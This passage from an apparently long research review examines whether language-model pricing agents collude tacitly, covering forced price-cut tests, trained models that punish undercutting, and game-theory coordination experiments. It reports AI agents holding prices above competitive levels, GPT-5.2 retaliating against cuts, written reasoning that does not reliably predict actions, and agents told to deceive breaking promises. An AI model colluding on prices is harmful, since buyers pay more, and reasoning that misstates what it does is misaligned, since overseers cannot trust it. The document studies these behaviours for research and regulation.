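If sellers coordinate only because they use the same model, sellers in markets that mix models should collude much less. The average collusion index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market that mixed Gemini and Claude had the highest index, even though its sellers opened at different prices.

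Lee attributes the final price to where the models start and when they stop adjusting. Gemini's price started highest and also stopped falling at the highest level. Claude and Gemini rarely changed their prices after round 30, so the market usually stayed where it was by then. Two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers therefore reached higher prices than four DeepSeek sellers did. Two Claude sellers, which started lower, raised prices less. In the market with all four models, the single Gemini seller's rivals brought its price down, and 10 of 20 runs ended near the Nash price.

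The evidence for any particular combination of models is weaker than this account suggests. After a correction for testing seven mixed combinations, only the four-model market's low index remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. The result for Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs.

### Why the price leader earned least

In price leadership, one firm sets a high price and others follow. In Lee's two-model markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. GPT earned less than all three, apparently because it tended to be more expensive just after its rivals had cut their prices and cheaper just after they had raised them.

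In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, each DeepSeek seller serves 25% of the buyers and earns 0.197 a round, while each Gemini seller serves 20% and earns 0.167. The Gemini sellers' slightly higher margin doesn't make up for the buyers they lose. A Gemini seller that lowered its price to 1.79 would earn 0.187.

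The gap lasted because the Gemini sellers seldom closed it. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Lee compares this with a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which a cartel limits its output to keep the price high. Sellers outside the cartel benefit from the high price without limiting their own output, so they earn more.

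When one seller leads on price and others follow, the leader can seem to be making an offer that the others accept. Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-seller markets, where one agent held a high price and the other profited by pricing just below it. Lee's results show how this pattern could arise without an offer. One model starts high and stops cutting its price early, another stops slightly lower, and the difference between their habits determines which one leads. The higher price may still influence the follower, but the leader doesn't have to set it for that purpose.

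### The first thirty rounds

One objection is that Lee's agents responded to their rivals. Gemini opened at 3.00 but usually ended much lower, and it changed its price in half of rounds 2 to 30. Lee estimated how much each model changed its price in response to the gap between its own price and its cheapest rival's in the previous round. The estimate for Gemini was 0.41, so a Gemini seller 50 cents above its cheapest rival cut its price by about 20 cents. The estimates were 0.35 for DeepSeek, 0.12 for Claude and 0.07 for GPT. After round 30, the estimates fell to 0.14 for DeepSeek and to 0.05 or less for the others.

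DeepSeek's results strengthen the reply. DeepSeek sellers averaged 0.24 on the collusion index in markets with only DeepSeek sellers but 0.87 in markets with two Gemini sellers, so their final prices must have depended on what their rivals did. Hiding the rival's price also lowered prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, which would be surprising if each agent simply charged its default price.

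A defender of the view can answer that agents may share a procedure as well as a number. They might all start near a round number, move towards the cheapest rival, and stop once prices stop changing. They would need to see each other's prices but not treat them as messages. This explanation fits Lee's results fairly well, but it makes the view harder to test, because some shared procedure could fit almost any series of prices.

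Forcing all four sellers to open at 1.50 and then letting them choose freely would separate the explanations. If the final price depends mainly on the starting point and on a habit of moving towards the cheapest rival, prices should stay low. If the agents communicate through their prices, they should sometimes be able to raise them again. Lee's design doesn't include this test, since every model chose its own opening price.

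Lee also used each company's cheapest models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Their replies averaged about 70 to 110 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room to work out a price. More capable agents may rely less on a fixed first answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in games where copies must choose differently, and two copies of GPT-4 set opening prices of 1.50 and 3.75 in one of Fish and colleagues' markets. But extra reasoning didn't help the GPT-oss models find a common answer, so reasoning for longer may not make a model depend less on its defaults.

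## The case that the high prices are habits nobody enforces

Shared defaults may explain how sellers arrive at a high price, but each seller could still gain by undercutting it. In a cartel, the prospect of retaliation deters undercutting. If the other seller wouldn't retaliate, the high price is only a habit, and it lasts because neither seller tries a lower one. On this view, most of the high prices in the language model experiments are habits.

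This view rests on a strict definition of collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts an outcome as collusive only if the players follow a penal code, which consists of a path of play and a punishment for each player who leaves it. The outcome must also leave a third party, such as the buyers, worse off than competition would. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) looks for three signs of collusion among agents that learn to bid for electricity sales: rivals punish a deviation and later forgive it, the pattern fails when agents are shortsighted, and a deviation would be profitable in the short term. Someone who knows only the prices and the demand formula can check only the third sign.

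Some evidence suggests that the high prices are habits. Once prices had settled in Lee's four-seller markets, the Gemini sellers responded to only about one in five new undercuts, and one of Bichler and colleagues' agents never responded to its rival's cuts. But the undercutting sellers chose when to cut, so something else may have changed at the same time. An experimenter has to force a cut to find out what it causes.

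### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, did this with language models, using the two-seller logit market and a second market in which agents trade an asset. They first let two agents play normally, then copied the market, including the price history and the agents' notes. In the copy, a script replaced one agent's price with a lower one for a single round, though the agent still wrote its own note for that round. Both versions then continued for several rounds, and the researchers compared the other agent's prices in the two.

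Language models choose their words partly at random, so two identical markets could drift apart even without a price cut. Tran and Yu therefore gave each call to a model a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and used the same seeds in both versions of the market. When neither version had a cut, models running on Tran and Yu's own computers gave identical replies in 94% to 98% of calls. For models reached through OpenAI's service, the figure was only 23% to 45%, because the service follows seeds only approximately. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but doesn't bias them.

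In Tran and Yu's example, both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price by 10%, to 1.63. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. The response per unit of the cut is

$$\frac{1.81-1.63}{1.81-1.63} = 1 .$$

A response above zero isn't necessarily a punishment. A seller's most profitable price for a single round is 1.62 when its rival charges 1.81, and 1.54 when the rival charges 1.63. A seller that considers only the current round would therefore lower its price by about 8 cents after an 18-cent cut, a response of 0.43. Tran and Yu calculate this best-response baseline for each market and count only a larger response as punishment.

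The next table shows how the cut changes the profit of the seller that makes it, calculated from the demand formula. That seller earns 0.367 instead of 0.328 in the round of the cut, then returns to a price of 1.81. The other seller reacts for one round and then returns too. The last column adds the two rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Other seller's next price | Response per unit | Cutter's profit in that round | Overall gain from the cut |
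|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0 | 0.328 | +0.039 |
| 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.287 | 0.000 |
| 1.63 | 1 | 0.230 | −0.054 |

One round of full matching is enough to make this cut unprofitable. But a best-response reaction already cancels the gain, so an unprofitable cut is weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu therefore rely mainly on the size of the response when they judge prompted models.

### Controls and a change of currency

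The test is useful only if it detects agents that punish. Tran and Yu told copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to hold the monopoly price and to charge the Nash price for one round after any substantial cut. When one copy cut its price to about 1.66, the other dropped from 1.92 to 1.47, a response of 1.72, which made the cut unprofitable. The response was 1.30 for Q-learners, whose reactions Calvano and colleagues had already documented.

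They also ran placebo agents, which have no reason to collude. These get the same prompt, except that it tells them to maximise profit in the current round and ignore later profits. If a placebo behaves like the ordinary agent, concern for the future can't explain the behaviour.

Another check is to change the unit of currency. If the sellers counted in dimes instead of dollars, every price, cost and profit would be ten times as large, but the market would otherwise be the same. The Nash price would move from 1.47 to 14.73 and the monopoly price from 1.92 to 19.25. Any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, would stay at the same point on the price index, but an agent following a fixed numerical habit would not. For example, an agent that always charges its cost plus 0.50 looks competitive at a cost of 1, because 1.50 is close to the Nash price. At a cost of 10 it charges 10.50, far below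 the Nash price, and its index falls to −0.94.

### How most prompted models responded

Tran and Yu tested nine models that set prices from a prompt alone. The table shows five of them, all open-weight and all given a prompt that never mentions competition or punishment. The last two columns give the other seller's response to a forced 10% price cut and a forced 10% price rise. A positive number means the other seller moved its price in the same direction as the forced change.

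| Model | Price index | Index with prices ×10 | Response to a cut | Response to a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B seem to run near-perfect cartels in the original currency. In the larger currency, Phi-4 prices slightly below the competitive level and Qwen3-32B prices much closer to it than before. Changing the currency doesn't change the sellers' incentives, so the high prices depend partly on how the models treat the numbers in the prompt.

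Most of the models also barely reacted to a price cut, and did so less than a seller maximising its current profit would. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose response to a larger forced cut was 0.51, somewhat above the baseline. But its placebo response was 0.48, so it doesn't seem to follow cuts as part of a plan to protect future profits.

A seller that read another seller's price rise as an offer should follow much of it, and even a seller interested only in the current round would raise its price a little. For Mistral-7B, this best-response baseline was 0.33, but the model followed by only 0.08. None of the five models followed a forced rise by more than 0.12. The rises lasted only one round, so a cautious seller might have been waiting to see whether the new price would last. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the models recognised an offer.

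Tran and Yu ran the two gpt-oss models with Fish and colleagues' prompt. Both models priced near the Nash level and responded to price cuts roughly as much as a best responder would, or less. The results also cast doubt on Fish and colleagues' evidence of rewards and punishments, a coefficient that measures how closely an agent's price follows its rival's previous price. When the prompt told the smaller gpt-oss model to ignore the future, its coefficient was 0.21, about twice GPT-4's, so an agent with no reason to punish can produce the same pattern more strongly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats the calculation with DeepSeek-V3.1 and finds the larger coefficient under the sales prompt, the opposite of Fish and colleagues' result.

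In the trading market, agents who know an asset's value decide how much to buy or sell, and they earn more jointly if each holds back. Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more aggressively and looked for retaliation in 140 tests. Only two showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. The tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because in most of them the traders saw only the market's total orders, and even agents instructed to punish hardly reacted under those conditions. But none of the 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders showed a significant response either.

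### GPT-5.2 answered the cuts

One prompted pricing model, GPT-5.2, behaved differently. Tran and Yu ran pairs of GPT-5.2 agents at a high reasoning setting, with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and note-keeping. After one seller cut its price by 10%, the other lowered its own by 1.01 per unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a best responder. Each of the eight sessions had only three cuts, and cuts in the same session aren't independent, but the estimate stays above 0.77 even if each session counts as a single observation.

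But the sessions rarely ended in anything like a cartel. The table shows the final index values as prices and compares average profit over the last 50 of the 100 rounds with Nash profit.

| Session | Final prices | Profit ÷ Nash profit | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 and 1.68 | 1.18 | Still falling |
| 2 | 1.63 and 1.65 | 1.15 | Low |
| 3 | 2.56 and 2.56 | 0.61 | Above the monopoly price |
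| 4 | 1.81 and 1.81 | 1.47 | Cartel-like |
| 5 | 1.57 and 1.57 | 1.18 | Low |
| 6 | 1.79 and 2.65 | 1.29 | Unequal |
| 7 | 2.25 and 2.40 | 0.71 | Still falling |
| 8 | 1.87 and 1.87 | 1.50 | Cartel-like |

The average profit was 1.14 times Nash profit, which is not significantly above 1. Prices generally started high and fell slowly, much as in Lee's markets, so the agents may have reached even the two cartel-like prices without proposing anything to each other.

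The sellers' responses to forced price cuts are harder to explain as habit. Tran and Yu rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions and forced six more cuts in each, and the other seller matched each one almost exactly. In session 4, both sellers returned to their old price one round later in five of the six cases. Tran and Yu then rebuilt session 4 with the same prices, history and notes, but changed the goal to profit in the current round. The other seller followed four cuts by only 0.40 on average, close to the best-response baseline of 0.43. The notes still included the instruction to match, but the seller matched in full only when future profits mattered, so it was not just carrying out a written rule.

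This is the best evidence so far that a language model can defend a high price to protect later profits. It comes from one session and four cuts, and the researchers picked the two sessions because of their high prices. High reasoning effort alone doesn't seem to produce the behaviour, since the smaller gpt-oss model at its own high setting followed a cut by only 0.05.

Session 3 shows that agents can also plan to defend a bad price. Both sellers stayed at 2.56 for most of the session and earned less than they would have under competition. One seller planned to match any cut below 2.55 and return to 2.56 once the other did. According to the demand formula, a seller that dropped to 1.79 would have earned about 0.53 in that round instead of 0.14. If the other had matched and both had stayed at 1.79, each would have kept earning about 0.32 per round. A plan to match can't deter a cut that leaves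 both sellers better off, so the price lasted because neither seller tried one. GPT-5.2 can apparently respond to a rival's cuts and still keep its own price high out of habit.

### Two trained pairs with the same profits

If no seller cuts its price, we can't tell from the prices alone whether the others would punish a cut. Tran and Yu produced a clear example by training copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Before training, the model usually charged more than 8 and ignored the other seller. They used a form of reinforcement learning that runs a group of sessions, compares the profits that follow each price, and makes the model more likely to choose prices with above-average results.

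One rival played tit-for-tat, opening at the monopoly price and then copying the model's last price. It matched any undercutting a round later, so the model learned to keep its price high. The other rival cheated by cutting the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all rounds, often returning to the monopoly price in the round after a cut. The model learned to copy each cut one round late, which made it the cheaper seller whenever the cheater had gone back up. This exploited the cheater but didn't stop the cheating.

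The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table gives the results for the first training run against each rival.

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit ÷ Nash profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Response to a 10% rise | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut, in rounds of Nash profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

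Both pairs charge twice their cost in nearly every round and earn almost the same amount. In the pair trained against tit-for-tat, either seller could undercut the other without retaliation. Each had learned to avoid price cuts because tit-for-tat retaliated, but its new partner never would. In the other pair, when one seller cuts its price, its partner matches the cut, and the first seller then matches its partner. Most of the cut remains eight rounds later, so cutting loses money.

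When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, both again charged twice their cost. The model trained against the cheater matched its partner's price cut, so the partner lost 0.49 of a round's Nash profit by cutting. The other model ignored a price cut, so its partner gained 0.40. The test can therefore identify which seller in a high-priced market would enforce the price.

The enforcement was fragile. Seven of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that held a high price, but a 10% cut lost money in only four of those seven, and in two of the four the loss was small. The usual price of 2.00 is also above the monopoly price, so a small cut that the other seller matches can benefit both. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money.

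Training allowed a stronger punishment than matching a price cut. If the model answered a cut with a very low price, the cheater stopped cheating for ten rounds, and always doing this would have earned the model about 5% more than matching. The models didn't learn to do this in any of the nine runs. They tried such a price only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, and because the training method strengthens what a model already does, it can't teach a response the model almost never tries. Q-learners, which try every price at random, discovered the punishment in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about thirty times as much experience.

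Tran and Yu also forced the model to set the low price in one in ten of its responses to a cheat. The model then learned to use the low price in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mainly in situations like those it had met in training. In one run, it started a price war over a 20% cut in round 3 but merely followed the same cut in round 51, apparently because its training games had lasted 16 rounds and the prompt showed the round number. This looks more like a reflex tied to particular circumstances than an understanding of why punishment works.

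Numbers in the prompt could also override what the models had learned. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt, without explaining it. Sixteen of nineteen trained Qwen3-0.6B models then opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97% of their games, although none had done so before. Twelve of them charged it in at least 90% of all rounds.

The habit view faces a difficulty because matching another seller's price can itself be a habit. Tran and Yu count as enforcement any response that goes beyond the baseline and makes price cuts unprofitable, whatever produces it. By that standard the cheater-trained pair enforces its price, although each seller only copies the last price it saw. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso set a stricter standard in their study of Q-learners, where a punishment scheme has to respond to departures from a particular path and make them unprofitable. The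 cheater-trained models don't meet this standard, because they follow a rise as readily as a cut and defend whatever price prevails. The Q-learners fail for a different reason. They respond to a forced rise by lowering their own prices, by 1.26 per unit in Tran and Yu's test. Under either definition, a seller can make cheating unprofitable without having sent or understood a signal.

### What the written reasoning proves

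Unlike Q-learners, language models explain themselves, and their explanations often sound strategic. Tran and Yu counted how often pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation, then checked whether the agents retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its replies and did retaliate. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on mentioned them in about 15%, but followed price cuts no more than a best responder would. Someone reading only the text would have found fear of retaliation in both models.

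Letting agents talk didn't make their words more reliable. In one version of the trading market, each Qwen3-8B trader could send the other a short message every round. Between 79% and 84% of the messages the researchers analysed proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when the other was forced to deviate.

GPT-5.2's notes described its behaviour. One plan was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and on average the agents did this. Yet in the rebuilt session, changing the goal was enough to end full matching, even though the plan was still in the prompt. Fish and colleagues had shown with planted sentences that notes can change prices, but a note evidently doesn't determine what an agent will do.

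Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared stated intent with pricing in nine models. Pairs of copies of the same model played 300 rounds in the logit market and explained their reasoning before setting each price. Lee and Park classified each explanation as competitive, cooperative or neutral by the words it used. They classified a price as competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above it, and neutral if it was close to it. They then measured how much the proportions of the three categories differed between explanations and prices, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

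| Model | Gap between stated intent and pricing | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.33 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 | −2.20 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.41 | −1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.46 | −0.82 |

The two Claude models had the smallest gaps, and Sonnet 4.5 earned nearly the full monopoly profit. So a model can keep prices high while describing its intentions fairly openly. The six open-weight models never used cooperative language, and five of them earned less than they would have at the Nash price.

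A small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and Park compare proportions over the whole run. A model that wrote about cooperating in one half of the rounds and priced cooperatively only in the other half could still score a perfect 0. Their categories also fit tacit agreements poorly. Two sellers who both hold the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither charges more than the other did, while a seller who stays at a high price without noticing that its rival has undercut it counts as cooperative. Lee and Park never forced a price cut, so their results don't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have defended its price.

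Written reasoning is therefore useful mainly for suggesting what to test. An agent that plans to match a rival's price cuts may do so, as GPT-5.2 did, but the only way to confirm it is to cut the rival's price and see whether the agent follows.

### What a one-round cut can miss

A seller that tolerates one price cut might still punish a rival that keeps cutting, and a one-round test would wrongly classify that seller as passive. People often give competitors this benefit of the doubt. Tran and Yu acknowledge the problem, which their use of fairly large cuts only partly solves. A natural next step would be a longer test in which the cheating seller keeps charging the most profitable price every round.

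Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake. Even if an agent punishes a single price cut, a rival may still profit from a cleverer plan, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found with Q-learners. They could calculate the best plan exactly because a Q-learner's table has only 225 rows. A language model's price may depend on a hundred rounds of history and a page of notes, so experimenters can only test a sample of deviations. GPT-5.2 matched the cuts that Tran and Yu made, but another way of cheating might still be profitable.

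The range of models is also narrow. The trained models have between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones might learn to punish in ways that these did not. GPT-5.2 is the only frontier model Tran and Yu tested on pricing. They did not test GPT-4, whose high prices prompted much of this research, or any frontier model from another company. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a similar test of a newer pricing model.

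The habit view is well supported for small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose prices shift with the currency and whose sellers mostly don't punish price cuts. The most capable model the study tested on pricing is also the one that punished them, so the view may describe weaker models better than stronger ones. One model isn't enough to establish a trend, though, and GPT-5.5, a later model that Tran and Yu tested only in the trading market, played the competitive equilibrium there.

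### Why competition law cares about agreement

Competition law targets agreements between people, so high prices alone are generally not illegal. Lee notes that legal scholars are still debating whether the law can apply to collusion by autonomous agents, and who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

A forced deviation test addresses the economist's question of what keeps a price high, but it can't settle whether an agreement exists in this legal sense. Two managers who promise each other to keep prices up have made an agreement even if neither would punish the other for breaking it. Two GPT-5.2 agents that match each other's price cuts may be enforcing a high price even though nobody at either firm has agreed to anything. The test is still useful to a regulator who wants to bring the price down. If sellers charge too much because their models misread the market, a different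 prompt or model may fix the problem. If each seller deters the other from cutting its price, the regulator also has to deal with the retaliation.

Liability based on conduct could also fall on an unexpected firm, because the price leaders in Lee's markets often earned less than their followers.

To run the test, a regulator would need to copy the sellers' agents or rebuild their market in a simulation. If it had access to the prompts, it could also rewrite the sentence that states the agents' goal, as Tran and Yu did in session 4.

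## Whether a move is understood: turn-taking, forgiveness and card-game conventions

When an agent ignores a rival's price rise, pricing experiments rarely show whether it missed the offer or declined it, because ignoring the offer is usually profitable in the short run. In other games, experimenters can choose the payoffs so that a player who understands another player's moves has good reason to respond.

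### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 7 if both choose A, and the reverse if both choose B. Both get nothing if their choices differ.

If the players choose independently, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is a random one. Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 chooses A. Player 1 is indifferent between the options when

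$$10q = 7(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{7}{17},$$

and then earns $70/17$, or about 4.1 a round. The choices match only 48% of the time. If the players instead take turns, with A in odd rounds and B in even ones, they always match and each averages 8.5.

Taking turns needs no enforcement. A player who expects the other to choose A earns nothing by choosing B, even if it prefers B, so an incentive to defect can't explain why a pair fails to alternate. The difficulty lies in starting. Suppose the pair has settled on A every round, and player 2 wants to take turns. If player 2 alone chooses B, it loses the 7 it would have earned that round. Alternation would bring it an extra 1.5 a round, so it would need almost five rounds to recover the loss. Player 1 would give up 1.5 a round by agreeing, and may not recognise the choice of B as a proposal to alternate.

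A shared default can help two agents coordinate, but on an outcome that pays them unequally. In a single-round example from Sinishaw and colleagues, matching choices pay one player 3 and the other 2. Two agents that both pick A earn those amounts, compared with 1.2 each if they randomize independently. If they repeat that default, the same player gets the larger payoff every time.

People often do alternate when they play the game repeatedly, according to earlier experiments cited in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawkins and Goldstone's 2016 experiment with a related game, in which two people earn money only if they choose different options and one option pays more. Pairs took turns much more often when they could watch each other move towards an option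 before committing, and some alternated almost perfectly. A player who starts towards the better option can still turn back, so signalling this way risks little. Sellers who set their prices at the same moment have no comparable signal.

Equal earnings are poor evidence of turn-taking, because long winning streaks can even out over time. Papadopoulos and colleagues had Q-learners compete repeatedly for a single prize. The learners' total rewards often scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fairness, but on one measure of alternation the learners did 34% to 74% worse than agents that moved at random.

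### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this with language models, using GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. In the Battle of the Sexes, one of GPT-4's partners was a program that alternated between the options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time. With payoffs of 10 and 7, that would earn GPT-4 an average of 5 and its partner 3.5. If GPT-4 had alternated too, both would have averaged 8.5. Renaming or reordering the options made no difference, and when the researchers changed the payoffs, GPT-4 switched to whichever option it then preferred.

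The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 as an outside observer. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it also began to alternate from round 6. So GPT-4 could identify the pattern well before it acted on it, and its earlier failure to alternate was not due to an inability to predict its partner's moves.

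The format probably contributed, because GPT-4 had to answer with a single token and couldn't first think about its partner in writing. The prediction gave it an intermediate step, which a model that reasons at length before answering might take unprompted. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in the version published in 2025 the predict-first prompt also improved coordination with human players and made them more likely to believe their partner was a person.

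An agent still needs only prediction to match a program that alternates regardless of the other player's moves. The program made no proposal and couldn't have accepted one. The problem is harder for two agents that adapt to each other. *FAIRGAME* tests this case by pairing agents for ten rounds without messages. The study covers four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in five languages, and gives each agent a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality without revealing it to the other.

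Across this game and the prisoner's dilemma, outcomes depended on the model, the language and the personalities. The effect of language is hard to explain if agents respond mainly to each other's moves, since a move means the same thing in a French game as in a Vietnamese one. The personalities can also create or prevent coordination without either agent interpreting the other's moves. If a selfish agent always chooses its own preferred option and a cooperative one always chooses its partner's, they will match in every round, earning 10 and 7 respectively. Two such selfish agents will never match and will earn nothing, and so will two such cooperative ones. A high rate of matching is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the agents also take turns getting their preferred option.

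### Two tit-for-tat players after one slip

The prisoner's dilemma adds a temptation that the Battle of the Sexes lacks. With the usual payoffs, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation for as long as neither player makes a mistake. Here player A slips in round 2:

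| Round | A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (slip) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

Each player is now responding to a move the other has already reversed, so they stay out of step indefinitely and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second slip may put them back in step or leave both defecting. If slips keep happening at random, the pair eventually spends equal time in all four combinations of moves and averages 2.25 points, however rare the slips are.

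One generous move can end the feud at this stage. If B cooperates in round 3 instead of retaliating, it scores 2 less in that round but 3 instead of 0 in the next. Making peace is harder once both players have begun to defect. A player that then cooperates drops from 1 to 0 while the other collects 5. If the other plays tit-for-tat, it will cooperate in the next round, but peace returns only if the first player also cooperates in that round, straight after being exploited. If the first player goes back to copying, the two will take turns defecting again. A peace offering therefore works only if the other player recognises it at once or the player making it persists.

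### How readily models forgive

Against a program that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it also scored well, since defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 5 a round with the usual payoffs. When they told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect only once, it defected throughout. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it forgave the defection and cooperated again in round 3. Here the experimenters supplied the charitable interpretation, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer it from the moves.

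*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) measured forgiveness in tournaments where each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. In the tournament with three language models, that chance was 10%. The table shows how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had exploited it, and right after both had defected.

| Model | After being exploited | After both defected |
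|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Tit-for-tat would score 0 in both columns, so all three models have some ability to end a cycle of retaliation. But forgiving at a fixed rate requires no understanding of the partner. If a model forgave apparent mistakes more readily than deliberate attacks, that would be evidence that it interprets its partner's moves.

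The results suggest that the models adjust somewhat to their opponents. In an earlier tournament made up mostly of hand-written strategies, GPT-4o-mini forgave exploitation only 16% of the time and Gemini 3%. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a player that moved at random, those rates rose to 23% and 11%. The models may have noticed that some defections were meaningless. The averages might also have changed because different opponents exploited the models in different circumstances.

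### Silent agents and talking agents

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) added random errors to the game. Both players were Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. A program reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10%, and the prompt warned that players could take unintended actions. The agents believed that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but every game lasted 30 rounds. In one condition the agents could send each other a sentence every round, and in the other they could not send messages.

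The researchers illustrate each condition with one game between two agents told only to do well for themselves. In the silent game, the agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". After that, one returned to cooperation as the other retaliated, much as two tit-for-tat players would. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

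Across all the games, these agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. The difference is statistically clear, since the confidence intervals don't overlap, but it is smaller than it appears from the two illustrated games, because even with messages the agents usually kept defecting.

A rate of 9% makes silent offers very hard to recognise. Suppose both players have just defected, and one of them now cooperates. If agents intend to cooperate in 9% of such cases, and the program reverses one move in ten, the chance that the cooperation was deliberate is

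$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.9}{0.09 \times 0.9 + 0.91 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47 .$$

A partner that ignored the move could be reasoning correctly, since the move was slightly more likely to be a slip than an offer. At the talking agents' offer rate of 22%, the probability that the move is an offer rises to 0.72, even before the partner reads the message. Rare offers are therefore hard to believe, which gives players less reason to make them.

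The messages were useful because they were mostly honest. Agents with no special instructions broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of theirs, and their messages carried almost no information about their next move. As in the laboratory markets where people could chat, messages clarified intentions that moves had left ambiguous.

The silent condition is an imperfect test of signalling through moves because its prompt included the sentence "You cannot communicate with your opponent in any way", which may have discouraged the agents from treating a move as a message. A fairer version would leave out the message channel without saying that communication is impossible.

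### Fixed partners and shuffled partners

Offering peace through a cooperative move is only worthwhile if the other player will be there to respond, so players who use moves as signals should cooperate more with a fixed partner than with a new one each round. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner over 100 rounds and 28.5% of the time with shuffled partners, according to data from Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022) that Gao and Raffo (2026) use in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*.

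Gao and Raffo gave five small open-weight models a similar game, in which exploiting a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, with both fixed and shuffled partners. Gemma 7B cooperated slightly less with shuffled partners (88%) than with a fixed one (93%). Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when their partners changed, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%. Two copies of Qwen thus earned the full reward for cooperation in every round, and would look like ideal partners from their results alone.

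The comparison favours the view that small models follow a default, but the two conditions differed in more than the partner. In the shuffled condition, the agent saw no history of its opponents and they had no memory, so the agent had nothing to respond to. The fixed-partner prompt described the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow", which might have weakened any tendency to reciprocate. Each model also played only one sequence of 100 rounds per condition.

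### Numbers from another agent and numbers from a program

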